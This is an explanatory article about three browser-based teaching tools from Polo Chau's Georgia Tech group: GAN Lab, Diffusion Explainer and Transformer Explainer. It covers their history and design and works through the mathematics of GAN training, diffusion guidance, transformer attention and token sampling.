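# GAN Lab, Diffusion Explainer and Transformer Explainer: Polo Chau's browser tools for teaching how AI models work

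## What are the three explainers, and why were they built?

GAN Lab, Diffusion Explainer and Transformer Explainer are free *explainers*, interactive web pages that each teach how one kind of generative AI model works by letting the reader operate it. The research group of Duen Horng "Polo" Chau, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech), released them in 2018, 2023 and 2024, with partners at Google and IBM. They are for *non-experts*, people without training in machine learning, and need only a web browser.

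A *generative model* is a program that produces new data, such as text or images, resembling the data it learned from. The models on these pages are *neural networks*, which are layers of simple arithmetic whose results depend on many adjustable numbers. *Training* sets those numbers. The computer runs the network on example data, measures how far off the result is, shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this thousands of times or more. *Inference* is using the trained model to compute an output from an input. *Hyperparameters* are the few settings that a person has to choose because they aren't learned from the data. Examples are the learning rate, which is the size of each shift during training, and the *temperature*, which makes a chatbot's choice of words more or less predictable.

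### What a visitor meets

GAN Lab opens with a diagram of a generative adversarial network, or GAN, and a plot of colored dots. A GAN pairs a generator, a neural network that turns random numbers into fake samples, with a discriminator, a second network that scores how likely a sample is to be real. GANs became known for producing realistic images, but the networks in GAN Lab handle only points on a flat surface, which are much easier to draw. Green dots are real samples and purple dots are fakes. When the visitor presses play, training begins and the purple dots move toward the green ones. Visitors can change the hyperparameters during training, or paint a new pattern of green dots for the generator to match.

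Diffusion Explainer covers Stable Diffusion, a model that turns a written prompt into an image. The visitor picks one of 13 prompts (one asks for a bunny) and watches random noise become a picture over 50 steps. Changing the random seed changes the starting noise. The *guidance scale* sets how strongly the picture follows the prompt.

Visitors to Transformer Explainer type their own sentence. The page downloads GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, into the browser, where it computes a probability for each possible next *token* (a word, part of a word or a character). GPT-2 uses the Transformer, the same neural-network design as the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini. The page draws this design as colored bands running from the typed words to a ranked list of possible next tokens.

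GAN Lab trains a model as visitors watch, while Diffusion Explainer and Transformer Explainer show only inference. All three let visitors move between *levels of abstraction*. Visitors first see a diagram of the whole model and can then open finer detail, down to one stage of a training round in GAN Lab or one matrix multiplication in Transformer Explainer.

### Who built them, and when

Minsuk Kahng, then a Ph.D. student at Georgia Tech, led GAN Lab. Kahng, Thorat and colleagues (2018) presented the paper, *GAN Lab*, at IEEE VIS, the leading conference on visualization research, after 11 months of work. Three of the five authors, Nikhil Thorat, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, were at Google Brain, and the paper acknowledges feedback from Google's People + AI Research group (PAIR). GAN Lab also needs Google's TensorFlow.js library to run, because it lets a browser train a neural network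 on the visitor's own graphics chip. Thorat was a lead developer of the library's core.

The group next built *CNN Explainer* (Wang, Turko and colleagues, 2020), which covers a classifier rather than a generative model. It shows how a convolutional neural network, a standard design for recognizing what is in a photograph, arrives at its label. The group considered explaining training as well but decided against it, partly because a browser would have to download a lot of data and the network would take a long time to learn anything. Diffusion Explainer and Transformer Explainer, which came later, also cover only inference.

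Seongmin Lee led Diffusion Explainer. The ten authors included Hendrik Strobelt of IBM Research and Benjamin Hoover of both IBM Research and Georgia Tech. *Diffusion Explainer* (2023) appeared as a preprint in May 2023, and the team showed a poster at that year's VIS. A demonstration paper by Lee, Hoover and colleagues (2024), *Interactive Visual Learning for Stable Diffusion*, followed in April 2024, and a short paper appeared at VIS later that year.

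Aeree Cho, Grace Kim and Alexander Karpekov share first authorship of Transformer Explainer. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) introduced the tool in two pages, and the poster won the best poster award at VIS 2024. A demonstration at the AAAI conference followed in 2025. The full paper, which includes a controlled user study, appeared at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, in April 2026.

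Chau is an author of all these papers, but students did most of the building. Georgia Tech's *Transformer Explainer Shows How AI is More Math Than Human* (2026) credits Cho, Karpekov and Kim with leading the development and describes Chau as the supervisor. It lists Lee, Hoover, Zijie (Jay) Wang of CNN Explainer and Kahng, who had graduated in 2019, among those who assisted. The teams overlap a good deal, which helps explain why the pages look and behave in similar ways.

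### Where the form came from

The idea of a document that readers can operate predates the deep learning boom. In *Explorable Explanations*, Bret Victor (2011) complained that a typical book or website "displays the author's argument, and nothing else." Such works don't help active readers, who ask questions, try out alternatives and doubt the author. Victor proposed interactive examples as a remedy. Kahng and colleagues trace the term "explorable explanations" to this essay and place GAN Lab in that category.

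Chris Olah and Andrej Karpathy did much to bring the approach to neural networks. Olah wrote illustrated essays, including one from 2014 on how a network bends and stretches the space its data lies in. Olah (2017) reported that by March 2017 readers had opened the essays more than two million times and some university courses used them. Karpathy wrote ConvNetJS, a small JavaScript library, and built web demos with it. In the best-known demo, a network learns to read handwritten digits while the visitor watches its neurons' activity.

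GAN Lab's closest predecessor is TensorFlow Playground, a Google page where anyone can train a small neural network on a scatter of dots by clicking, without writing code. Viégas and Wattenberg worked on both tools, and GAN Lab colors the discriminator's output the way the Playground does. *Direct-Manipulation Visualization of Deep Networks* (2017), the paper on the Playground by Daniel Smilkov, Shan Carter and others, suggests convolutional networks as one candidate for a similar tool. CNN Explainer came out three years later.

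Olah gave up his blog to co-edit Distill, an online journal for interactive articles about machine learning, which Kahng and colleagues cited in 2018 as sharing their goal. Distill announced a hiatus in July 2021. Its editors had become less certain that running a journal made more sense than encouraging authors to publish their own work (Distill, 2021). Chau's group was already doing roughly that, putting each tool on its own site and sending a conventional paper to a conference. It released Diffusion Explainer and Transformer Explainer after Distill had stopped publishing.

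### What the group found missing

In 2018, Kahng and colleagues observed that most interactive teaching tools covered simpler models, while most visual tools for complex models were built for experts who wanted to inspect or repair their own. Two expert tools for GANs already existed. Beginners had the usual boxes-and-arrows diagram, which names the parts of a GAN but does not show how the generator and discriminator change each other during training. *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning*, a 2018 survey by Hohman, Kahng, Chau and colleagues, defined non-experts as people who typically know nothing about deep learning and may or may not have a technical background. The tools it cited for them were TensorFlow Playground and a few similar pages.

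CNN Explainer addressed a more specific complaint. Existing pages showed either a network's overall structure or the arithmetic inside it, and none connected the two. Wang and colleagues had interviewed four instructors and surveyed 19 people who had studied these networks. Nine of the 19 named the connection between mathematics and structure as one of their biggest challenges, according to Wang's September 2024 slides, *Democratizing Human-Centered AI with Web-Based Visual Explanation and Interactive Guidance*. That was the most common answer, but several others got eight votes each. Ten of the 19 were Ph.D. students, so the survey is better evidence about machine learning courses than about the general public.

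The case for Diffusion Explainer was based on a review of literature and online material. Articles on how Stable Diffusion works assumed knowledge of machine learning, and beginner guides mostly covered how to install it or write prompts.

By the time Transformer Explainer appeared, learners could already choose among popular blog posts, video lectures, a 3D visualization and at least one interactive tutorial. Cho and colleagues objected that these tended to put the mathematics first, and that many either fixed the prompt and the output or skipped the step that turns the model's probabilities into a word. The criticism is reasonable, but the gap it identifies is narrower than the one Kahng found, and the claims of novelty are narrower too. GAN Lab was the first interactive tool of any sort on GANs for non-experts, while the 2026 CHI paper claims to be the first to show all the parts of a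 Transformer as a single flow of tokens.

### How the case for public education changed

The GAN Lab paper justifies the tool mainly as a way to widen access. Training a neural network normally took a powerful server, and a server that trained a separate model for every visitor would soon slow down. Training the model in each visitor's browser removed the cost of the server and the wait to use it. Kahng told Georgia Tech in September 2018 that interactive tools like this would significantly broaden people's access to AI technologies. Kahng also recalled coming to feel, as a master's student working on recommender systems, that explaining a system mattered as much as building it.

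The paper imagines two people using this access, both technical professionals rather than typical members of the public. Alice, a data scientist at a technology company, has a basic knowledge of machine learning, and Bob is a machine learning engineer.

In *Go hands-on with interactive AI visualizations*, Pearce (2020) introduced a series of interactive articles by Google's PAIR team with a more civic argument, that people who have not studied AI must still be able to ask critical questions about it, such as whether a system is fair. Chau's group made a similar argument three years later, when image generators had become publicly controversial. The Diffusion Explainer preprint opens with Lensa, a photo app built on Stable Diffusion that had 5.8 million downloads in the first week of December 2022. It then describes artists' accusations of style theft and policymakers' discussions of copyright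 and malicious use, and concludes that people in many fields urgently need to understand these models and talk with those who build them.

The imagined users changed accordingly. They include Jenny, a graphic designer, and Troy, a government policymaker who wants artists to be compensated when a model has exploited their work. Troy has heard of software that is supposed to trace a generated image back to particular artists. After exploring Diffusion Explainer, he decides that such tracing cannot work from the image alone, because the prompt matters too, and that the problem needs more research. This is a slightly odd conclusion to draw from the tool, because what a model took from an artist depends largely on its training data, and Diffusion Explainer shows what happens after training. Still, the scenario shows that the intended audience now included policymakers. Wang's 2024 slides, under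 the slogan "Explain AI to everyone," also list policymakers and everyday users alongside students and developers.

Transformer Explainer added the aim of correcting a mistaken picture of what a chatbot is. This was there from the first short paper in 2024, whose imagined user, a Professor Rousseau, teaches a class of over 300 in which some students regard these models as "magic." Rousseau also worries that people treat temperature as a "creativity" control, and uses the slider to show that it only reshapes the probabilities of the next token. (The authors do not quite shake the habit themselves. The same sentence describes temperature as a balance between deterministic and "more creative" outputs.)

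By March 2026, the concern had shifted from students to the general public. In the Georgia Tech article, Cho said that language models can seem "almost like a person with their own will and personality." She said this misperception has real consequences, citing teenagers who had made poor decisions after conversations with the models. Cho hopes that people who know that a model predicts a probability distribution over the next token will be slower to take its answers as absolute. Karpekov wanted to close the gap between everyday experience and technical reality so that people do not see AI tools as human-like or sentient. He argued that explaining the architecture helps users recognize the language as "a product of computation."

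Cho makes the commonsense argument that someone who has seen a model rank several plausible next words has a concrete reason to doubt the one it outputs.

Karpekov's point about sentience is weaker. Watching the arithmetic shows that the model isn't magic, but learning that it is a computation won't change the mind of anyone who thinks a computation could be sentient.

Chau's statements are milder than the students'. In an April 2022 interview for Georgia Tech's *Faces of Research*, Chau described a research program that combines "what people and machines do best" and presented GAN Lab and CNN Explainer as accessible tools "for students and experts alike." In the 2026 article, Cho and Karpekov talk about misperception and sentience, while Chau talks about the university's mission of opening up higher education, which the tool extends to "anyone with a web browser." Kahng made a similar case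 in 2018. The warnings about teenagers and sentience are Cho's and Karpekov's, but there is no sign that Chau disagrees with them. Chau co-authored the CHI paper, which says that many learners see Transformers as magical or treat them as human.

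## How do GAN Lab and Diffusion Explainer show a model at work?

GAN Lab trains a very small model while the visitor watches, whereas Diffusion Explainer shows stored results from a full-sized model. Most of the differences between the two pages follow from this.

### The game inside a GAN

Let G(z) be the fake sample that the generator makes from a random input z, and D(x) the discriminator's score for a sample x, from 0 (certainly fake) to 1 (certainly real). Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, who introduced GANs in 2014, compared the generator to a counterfeiter and the discriminator to the police. Training sets the two networks against each other over a single number, V. Kahng and colleagues describe it in words, and *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014) gives the full formula:

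min over G, max over D: V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E is an average, taken over real samples in the first term and random inputs in the second. Training the discriminator raises V by moving its scores for real samples toward 1 and its scores for fakes toward 0. Training the generator lowers V by producing fakes that score higher. Suppose the discriminator gives every real sample 0.9 and every fake 0.1. Then V is ln 0.9 + ln 0.9, or about −0.21. If the fakes improve until the discriminator can do no better than score everything 0.5, V falls to 2 ln 0.5, or about −1.39. Against the best possible discriminator, V can go no lower, and it reaches this minimum only when the fakes have the same distribution as the real samples, a result set out in *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018).

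Training may never reach that point. Goodfellow explains in the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) that the proof of convergence assumes one can adjust each network's output freely at every point. Real training can only adjust the network's parameters, so the proof does not apply.

### What the screen shows

The *model overview graph* on the left of GAN Lab looks like the diagram in most GAN tutorials, but it contains miniature plots that change as the model trains. It has two large boxes for the networks and six small ones for data. Arrows running left to right show the calculation, and two loops running back show the training signal. The buttons for each hyperparameter are beside the part they affect.

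Kahng and colleagues added this graph after pilot users struggled with their first design. That version could already train a GAN, but it presented a long list of hyperparameters. Users, including machine learning experts, found it hard to use and interpret because they had to keep track of which setting belonged to which part of the model. If experts needed the graph, beginners probably needed it more, though Kahng and colleagues report the pilot informally and don't say how many users took part.

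The *layered distributions* view in the middle puts enlarged versions of the plots on one set of axes, and visitors can switch six layers on and off. The heatmap is probably the most useful layer. It colors the background by the discriminator's score, with green where a point would probably be classified as real, purple where it would probably be classified as fake, and gray where the score favors neither. Pink lines on the fake samples show gradients. Each line points in the direction that would make the sample score as more real, and a longer line means a larger gradient.

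The generator is harder to draw because it is a rule for moving points. GAN Lab lays a square grid over the random inputs and shows where the generator sends each cell. The resulting grid is stretched and folded, and darker where many samples fall in a small area. Early users could not connect this shape with the original grid, so Kahng and colleagues animated the change from one to the other, which they report was "immediately clear to all users."

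Line charts on the right track each network's *loss*, the error that training tries to reduce, and the distance between the real and fake distributions. Visitors need the distance charts because GAN losses are easy to misread. When one network improves, the other's loss usually rises, and a successful run ends with the discriminator guessing. Synced's news article on the launch, *Georgia Tech & Google Brain's GAN Lab Visualizes Model Training in Browsers* (2018), said that loss falls and accuracy rises as training progresses, which describes an ordinary classifier rather than a GAN.

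### Training one network at a time

Training takes thousands of rounds, far too many to follow at full speed, so GAN Lab offers three levels of stepping:

- One click can run a single round, which the paper calls an epoch.
- Separate buttons train only the discriminator or only the generator.
- Slow motion takes each network in turn through five steps: run the generator, run the discriminator, compute the loss, compute the gradients and update the network.

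The separate buttons do most to explain the game. Training the discriminator changes the background and leaves the fakes where they are, while training the generator moves the fakes and leaves the background alone. (The paper attributes both effects to the discriminator button, evidently a slip.)

Kahng and colleagues demonstrate this with Alice, an invented data scientist, and a set of real points that roughly form a line. Alice clicks the generator button a few times. The fakes move toward the real points, then overshoot them, because they follow the green background and it extends beyond the real points. The discriminator has not yet adjusted to the new fakes. Alice then trains only the discriminator. No point moves, but the background changes color as the boundary between "real" and "fake" shifts, and the fakes' gradients now point in a more useful direction. Alternating between the two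 buttons brings the fakes onto the line.

The overshoot follows from the formula. Real samples appear only in the first term of V, which the generator cannot affect. The generator gets information about real data only through the discriminator's scores, so an out-of-date discriminator causes updates in the wrong direction.

Bob, the invented engineer, experiments with the hyperparameters. When the fake points swing back and forth around the real ones, he lowers the discriminator's learning rate, which makes the swinging worse. Lowering the generator's rate instead reduces it. Bob also finds that updating the discriminator three times for each generator update speeds up convergence, because a stronger discriminator provides stronger gradients. These are scripted examples on tiny datasets, so they aren't reliable rules for training GANs.

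### Mode collapse

Next, Bob picks a pattern with three separate clusters, adds layers to both networks and presses play. Within seconds the fakes seem to vanish. Bob hides the real samples and finds all the fakes piled on a single point.

This is *mode collapse*, in which the generator produces only a few of the kinds of sample in its training data. A mode is roughly one cluster. *A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) uses the term *complete collapse* only for the worst case, in which the generator makes just one sample, as happens to Bob.

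One of GAN Lab's distance charts puts a number on the problem. The program divides the plane into cells and works out what share of the real samples, R(i), and of the fake samples, F(i), falls in each cell i. It then computes the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(R ‖ F) = −Σ R(i) × log(F(i) / R(i))

Suppose there are only two cells, each with half the real samples, and the generator puts 90% of its fakes in the first. The divergence is then −[0.5 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.5 ln(0.1/0.5)], or about 0.51 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. A perfect match would give zero. If the second cell's share of fakes falls to 1%, the divergence rises to 1.61, and if it falls to zero, the divergence is infinite. GAN Lab also charts the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and is always finite. It is about 0.10 for the 90/10 split and 0.22 when every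 fake is in one cell.

Training can still miss a cluster, even though KL divergence in this direction heavily penalizes doing so. One possible reason is that the generator's training resembles the same calculation with R and F swapped. After the swap, a total collapse into one of the two cells gives a divergence of only ln 2, about 0.69, and the severe penalty applies instead to fakes where there is no real data. A generator that cannot cover both clusters without scattering points in the gap between them may therefore do better by covering only one. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) makes this argument about a modified loss that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed because the original could leave the generator with almost no gradient.

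The 2020 review also considers the training algorithm as a source of collapse and instability. This explanation fits Bob's experience better, because collapse happens more often when he makes the networks larger, even though a larger generator should cover three clusters more easily. Kahng and colleagues described the exact cause as an active research topic.

### Why dots and not faces

Image-making GANs work in far more than two dimensions. A gray image of 28 by 28 pixels is a point in 784 dimensions, one for each pixel. To plot a collection of such images, GAN Lab would have to compress them to two dimensions, and visitors would have to understand the compression as well as the GAN. The text below the tool, *Play with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs) in your browser!* by Polo Club (Chau's group), says that a GAN for two-dimensional points has no real application. Its advantage is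 that visitors can see the whole distribution at once.

Small models also suit the browser. TensorFlow.js uses the graphics chip through WebGL, a browser feature built for drawing. Browsers could not calculate and redraw the page at the same time, so the program had to alternate between the two, and larger models would have slowed it down.

Kahng and colleagues expect the general procedure that visitors learn in GAN Lab to carry over to images: how the parts interact, how data flows and how the losses drive the updates. But they call it an open research problem whether particular behaviors, such as mode collapse, would be easy to reproduce in higher dimensions, where more parameters interact and results are less predictable.

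Mode collapse does occur with images. The 2022 work on GANs shows a model trained on handwritten digits that produces only sixes. *Welcome to GAN Playground* warns users of a different browser tool, which trains GANs on small pictures, that they are "more likely" to see a failure such as mode collapse than steadily improving images. The practical advice is doubtful, because Bob can't tell from GAN Lab whether three discriminator turns for each generator turn would also help a GAN that makes faces.

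### From a prompt to a picture

In Stable Diffusion, a network repeatedly predicts the noise in an image, and the program removes some of it each time. Stable Diffusion, like other diffusion models, has no discriminator. Diffusion Explainer's diagram has two main parts, a Text Representation Generator and an Image Representation Refiner, and clicking on either part shows its steps.

The online course chapter *Stable Diffusion Model* covers the same steps and credits Seongmin Lee's project as a main source. Its example prompt is "a cute and adorable bunny." Stable Diffusion splits this into five tokens and adds a start token and an end token. It always works with 77 tokens, so it fills the other 70 places with more end tokens, and it cuts longer prompts to fit. A text encoder then turns each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers.

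The encoder comes from CLIP, a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, that OpenAI trained to produce similar vectors for an image and its caption. CLIP's vectors for the bunny prompt are therefore likely to hold information about how such a picture looks, which allows the prompt to guide the image's generation.

Refinement begins with random noise. To save work, Stable Diffusion operates on a compressed version of the image rather than on pixels. The compressed version has 4 × 64 × 64, or 16,384, numbers, while the finished picture has 3 × 512 × 512, or 786,432. At each of the 50 steps, a neural network called the UNet uses the current compressed image, the text vectors and the step number to predict the remaining noise. An algorithm called the scheduler sets how much of that noise to remove. The program subtracts that amount and passes the result to the next step. After the last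 step, another network, the decoder, expands the compressed image to full size.

Visitors can stop at any step. Diffusion Explainer shows each intermediate result twice, as a small, rough picture and at full resolution. It doesn't show how the UNet works internally or how the model is trained. The paper *Diffusion Explainer* describes this as a deliberate choice to keep the page accessible.

### What the guidance scale does

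Telling the UNet about the prompt is usually not enough to produce an image that follows it closely. Stable Diffusion therefore makes two noise predictions at every step, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt. The difference between them measures the prompt's influence, and the guidance scale multiplies it:

noise = unprompted prediction + scale × (prompted prediction − unprompted prediction)

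Diffusion Explainer offers the values 0, 1, 7 and 20. To illustrate their effect, suppose the UNet predicts 0.20 for one of the 16,384 numbers without the prompt and 0.25 with it.

| Guidance scale | Calculation | Noise | Effect on the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 + 0 × 0.05 | 0.20 | The prompt has no influence |
| 1 | 0.20 + 1 × 0.05 | 0.25 | Hard to interpret |
| 7 | 0.20 + 7 × 0.05 | 0.55 | Realistic and close to the prompt |
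| 20 | 0.20 + 20 × 0.05 | 1.20 | Exaggerated |

The descriptions for 1, 7 and 20 come from the paper's invented policymaker, Troy, who tries each in turn. Lee and colleagues correctly call the result a weighted sum of the two predictions, though the term may suggest a compromise between them. Above 1, the result lies beyond the prompted prediction, farther from the unprompted one. At 7, it is seven times the prompted prediction minus six times the unprompted one. Bau Lab's *CS 7150 Final Project*, a student explanation of the same method, puts the usual range at about 5 to 10, so 7 is the only ordinary setting on Diffusion Explainer's slider, and the other three show what goes wrong outside that range.

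### Comparing two prompts

Diffusion Explainer pairs each prompt with another that differs by a few keywords. A second view runs both prompts side by side from the same starting noise, so any difference between the images comes from the words. For example, adding "in the style of cute pixar character" to a prompt for a bunny leaves the bunny's pose unchanged but makes the colors brighter and the image more like a cartoon.

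The view also draws each image's progress as a path of dots, one per step. A compressed image has 16,384 numbers, so the team used UMAP, an algorithm that places similar items near each other, to reduce them to a dot's two coordinates. The two bunny paths stay close together. In the 2023 version of the paper, the fictional designer Jenny also compares "a beautiful cityscape" with the same prompt with "very" added five times before "beautiful." Those images look quite different, and their paths separate at step 24, about halfway through.

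Jenny concludes that the Pixar phrase preserves the pose because it makes the paths diverge only slightly. This is closer to a restatement than an explanation, since similar images would produce nearby paths whatever made them similar. UMAP preserves close neighbors better than long distances, and the team found that a wide range of settings had no significant effect on the map's local structure. This supports using the map to see at which step two paths separate, but gives less support to Jenny's other inference, that the final cityscapes are much farther apart.

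### A live toy or a recording of the real model

Visitors to GAN Lab can draw a pattern that nobody has tried, and the model may fail on it in a way the tool's makers never saw. Diffusion Explainer, by contrast, shows only images that the group generated in advance, so visitors cannot type their own prompt or choose a guidance scale of 10. But its sliders respond immediately, and the images come from a model that people use in practice. Anyone who wants a different prompt can run Stable Diffusion elsewhere and add the prompt to the open-source code.

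The team had practical reasons for working this way. The alternative was WebGPU, a newer browser feature that gives web pages more direct use of the graphics chip than WebGL does. Developers at MLC had already generated images with Stable Diffusion in a browser and believed they were the first to do so. But the team noted in the 2024 paper that only Chrome supported WebGPU and that Stable Diffusion needed restricted settings to run. A single image took at least a few minutes. Training Stable Diffusion in a browser, as GAN Lab trains its GAN, was not feasible.

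Browsers have improved a great deal since then. Beaufort (2025), in *WebGPU is now supported in major browsers*, reported that Chrome, Edge, Firefox and Safari all supported WebGPU, with gaps on Linux, some Android devices and older Macs. In January, Deshpande (2026), in *Browser-Based Stable Diffusion Project with WebGPU Acceleration*, described a home-made tool that runs Stable Diffusion on the visitor's own machine. Developers have also packaged newer image models for browsers, including Hugging Face's *Z-Image-Turbo*. In November, PyTorch's *ExecuTorch WebGPU* (2026) let developers run models from PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, in a browser without converting them to another framework's format.

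Browsers can run such models in 2026, but not yet fast enough to update an image as someone moves a slider. According to Hugging Face's *FLUX.2 Klein 4B, ONNX for the browser*, the model takes about 22 seconds to make a 512-by-512 image on a recent dedicated graphics card, after a first download of 6.5 GB. A class of 30 would download 195 GB in total. PrismML's *Introducing 1-bit and Ternary Bonsai Image 4B* describes compressed versions of the same model whose main component takes up 0.93 or 1.21 GB, down from 7.75 GB. WebML Community's *Bonsai Image · 4B* runs in a browser, but its developers call it experimental and have tested it mainly on Apple's expensive M4 Max and M5 Max chips.

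FLUX.2 Klein is fast partly because it takes only four steps, so learners would see little gradual refinement. Even if only half of the 22 seconds is spent on those steps, 50 steps at the same speed would take more than two minutes. Stable Diffusion is smaller and should need less time per step, so a live mode for visitors' own prompts now looks feasible on good hardware. Stored results are still better for comparing guidance scales or paired prompts on an ordinary laptop.

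Chau's group has since applied GAN Lab's live-training approach to diffusion in *Diffusion Explorer* (Helbling and Chau, 2025). Visitors draw a shape, and the page trains a small diffusion model on it in about ten seconds. Like GAN Lab, it uses TensorFlow.js and two-dimensional points. A time slider moves the points from random noise to the finished shape. Visitors can follow the jerky path of a single point or watch the whole cloud change smoothly, a contrast that Diffusion Explainer's pictures cannot show. But Diffusion Explorer has no prompts, so visitors still need Diffusion Explainer to see how words affect an image.

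## How does Transformer Explainer show a language model choosing its next word?

Unlike GAN Lab and Diffusion Explainer, Transformer Explainer runs a real model live. It can do this because the model, GPT-2 Small, has only about 124 million *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts.

### From words to vectors

A screenshot on software developer Simon Willison's blog, *Simon Willison's Weblog* (2024), shows the tool giving "blue" as the most likely next word after the prompt "the sky is." GPT-2 splits this prompt into three tokens: "the," "sky" and "is." Its vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, each with an ID number. The model uses the ID to look up the token's *embedding*, a vector of 768 numbers learned in training. It then adds a second learned vector that depends only on the token's position. Without this second vector, GPT-2 would have much less information about word order.

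Visitors who click on "Embedding" see each token's ID and position, the two vectors and their sum.

### Inside a block

The three vectors pass through 12 *blocks*, which have the same design but different parameters. Each block has two main stages. *Self-attention* moves information between tokens, and a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP) then processes each token separately.

Self-attention multiplies each token's vector by learned matrices to produce three shorter vectors. Roughly, the *query* represents the information that would be useful at this position, the *key* represents what the token has to offer, and the *value* is the information it passes on. Each block does this in 12 parallel *heads*, with 64 numbers in every query, key and value. One head computes:

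Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √64 + M) V

The rows of Q, K and V are the tokens' queries, keys and values. With three tokens, the calculation goes like this:

1. Multiply every query by every key. This gives a 3-by-3 grid of scores, with higher scores for closer matches.
2. Divide the scores by √64, or 8. Very large scores would give one token nearly all the weight.
3. Add the mask M, which is negative infinity wherever the key belongs to a later token than the query and zero elsewhere. GPT-2 learned by predicting each token from the ones before it, so it must not use later ones.
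4. Apply softmax to each row. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the row's total, which gives weights that add up to 1.
5. Use the weights to average the values.

Suppose the row for "is" has scores of 0 for "the," 2 for "sky" and 1 for "is" itself. The weights are then 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, so most of the information that "is" receives comes from "sky." In the row for "the," the mask blocks the other two tokens, so "the" gets all the weight.

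The page animates the steps up to the weights, and visitors can hover over any cell of the grid to read its value. The animation includes *dropout*, which randomly sets some values to zero during training. Dropout has no effect in a finished model, so the animation could omit it for beginners.

The block then joins the outputs of the 12 heads into 768 numbers per token, multiplies them by another matrix and adds the result to the vector that entered the stage. The MLP expands each vector to 3,072 numbers, applies a nonlinear function and shrinks it back to 768. The block again adds the result to the MLP's input. These additions are *residual connections*, which carry earlier information forward. Before each stage, *layer normalization* rescales the vectors to keep their values in a steady range.

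After the twelfth block, GPT-2 uses only the vector for the last token, "is." It multiplies this vector by one more matrix to get 50,257 *logits*, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary.

### From scores to a word

The last step turns logits into probabilities and draws a token. If zᵢ is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, the token's probability is:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

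This is softmax with every logit first divided by the temperature, T. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between logits, and one above 1 narrows them.

Visitors can also limit which tokens are eligible. *Top-k* keeps the k most likely tokens. *Top-p* keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In either case the remaining probabilities are scaled up to total 1. Suppose GPT-2 had only three candidates, "blue," "clear" and "falling," with logits of 2, 1 and 0:

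| Temperature | All three tokens | Top-k, k = 2 | Top-p, p = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.88, 0.12 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.73, 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.51, 0.31, 0.19 | 0.62, 0.38 | 0.51, 0.31, 0.19 |

Top-k always keeps two tokens here, while top-p keeps one, two or three, depending on how far the temperature has spread the probabilities. This interaction is hard to guess from the names of the settings, so it helps to let people move the sliders themselves.

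The expanded probabilities view shows the same sequence from left to right: logits, logits divided by temperature, the filtered list and the final probabilities. Hovering over a token shows the equation with that token's numbers filled in. When the visitor clicks "Generate," the program draws a token, adds it to the prompt and is ready to run the whole model again. An unlikely word drawn early therefore affects the text generated after it.

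The formula shows why Cho and colleagues object to calling temperature a "creativity" control. GPT-2 computes its logits before temperature is applied, and dividing them all by the same number doesn't change their order, so "blue" stays the most likely word at every temperature. Raising the temperature adds no new candidates and only makes GPT-2 output lower-ranked ones more often. In one of their examples, the leading candidate, "visualize," drops from 73% at a low temperature to 22% at a high one, barely ahead of four others that keep their original order.

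They are right about the mechanism, but "creativity" has some basis as a description of the resulting text, which does become more varied and more prone to nonsense. People are also slow to drop the label. One participant in their later user study praised the sliders but still spoke of "how much creativity I want it to have." The paper overcorrects when it denies that the model selects tokens randomly, because the model does draw them at random, with unequal odds.

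### Why the page looks the way it does

Cho and colleagues drew GPT-2 as an adapted *Sankey diagram*, a chart in which bands of different widths show quantities flowing from one place to another. Each token's band runs through the whole model, splitting and rejoining at attention. Queries are blue, keys are red, and the attention scores that combine them are purple. The more common diagram of boxes joined by lines works reasonably well for image models, because each box can hold a picture, but a vector inside GPT-2 does not look like anything.

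A band's width shows how many numbers the vector has. Visitors could easily misread this, since width in an ordinary Sankey diagram shows an amount of something. The MLP bands are four times as wide because they hold 3,072 numbers instead of 768, not because they are four times as important. Cho and colleagues also describe the striped bars for vectors as illustrative symbols that convey shape. The live values are in the attention grids and the probabilities.

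GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of 12 blocks, and the page shows one block and one head at a time. The heads appear as a stack of cards that visitors can cycle through. Moving to another block folds up the current one and unfolds the next, so that visitors keep their place.

Most of the arithmetic stays hidden until a visitor clicks a magnifying-glass icon or one of the bands. Grace Kim told Georgia Tech that existing resources tended to present every part and its mathematics at once, which Kim had found overwhelming as a learner. The expanded views open inside the main diagram, with the surroundings faded, so visitors can still see which part of the model they are in.

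Layer normalization, dropout and the nonlinear functions appear only as dots, and residual connections as thin lines. Hovering over them shows a short explanation, with a link to an article below the tool. Machine learning instructors had advised Cho and colleagues that these details could overwhelm beginners. That advice seems sensible for normalization. It is harder to judge for residual connections, because a visitor who overlooks the lines may think each block replaces the previous block's output, when it adds to it.

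The MLP also gets less space than its size justifies. The 12 MLPs contain about 57 million of GPT-2 Small's 124 million parameters, twice as many as the attention stages. Visitors can open an animation of the matrix multiplication, but the MLP is the only one of the tool's six main topics without interactive elements of its own.

To run the model in a browser, the team converted it from PyTorch to ONNX, a file format that lets different programs run the same model. The ONNX Runtime Web library then runs the model on the visitor's own computer. The browser downloads the model in several pieces at once and keeps it for later visits. Five example prompts with stored results work immediately, so people with slow connections can explore them while the model downloads. The sampling lesson depends on the live model because nobody could store results in advance for every sentence a visitor might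 type.

### Three rounds of changes

The first release had the flow diagram and the temperature slider and let visitors enter their own text, but it displayed only the first head of the first block. Visitors could tell from the diagram that there were more but couldn't view them. Cho and colleagues gathered comments from early users and three instructors, two of whom co-wrote the paper. These users and instructors said that multiple heads and blocks remained abstract without a way to compare them, and they wanted to see in more detail how the probabilities are computed.

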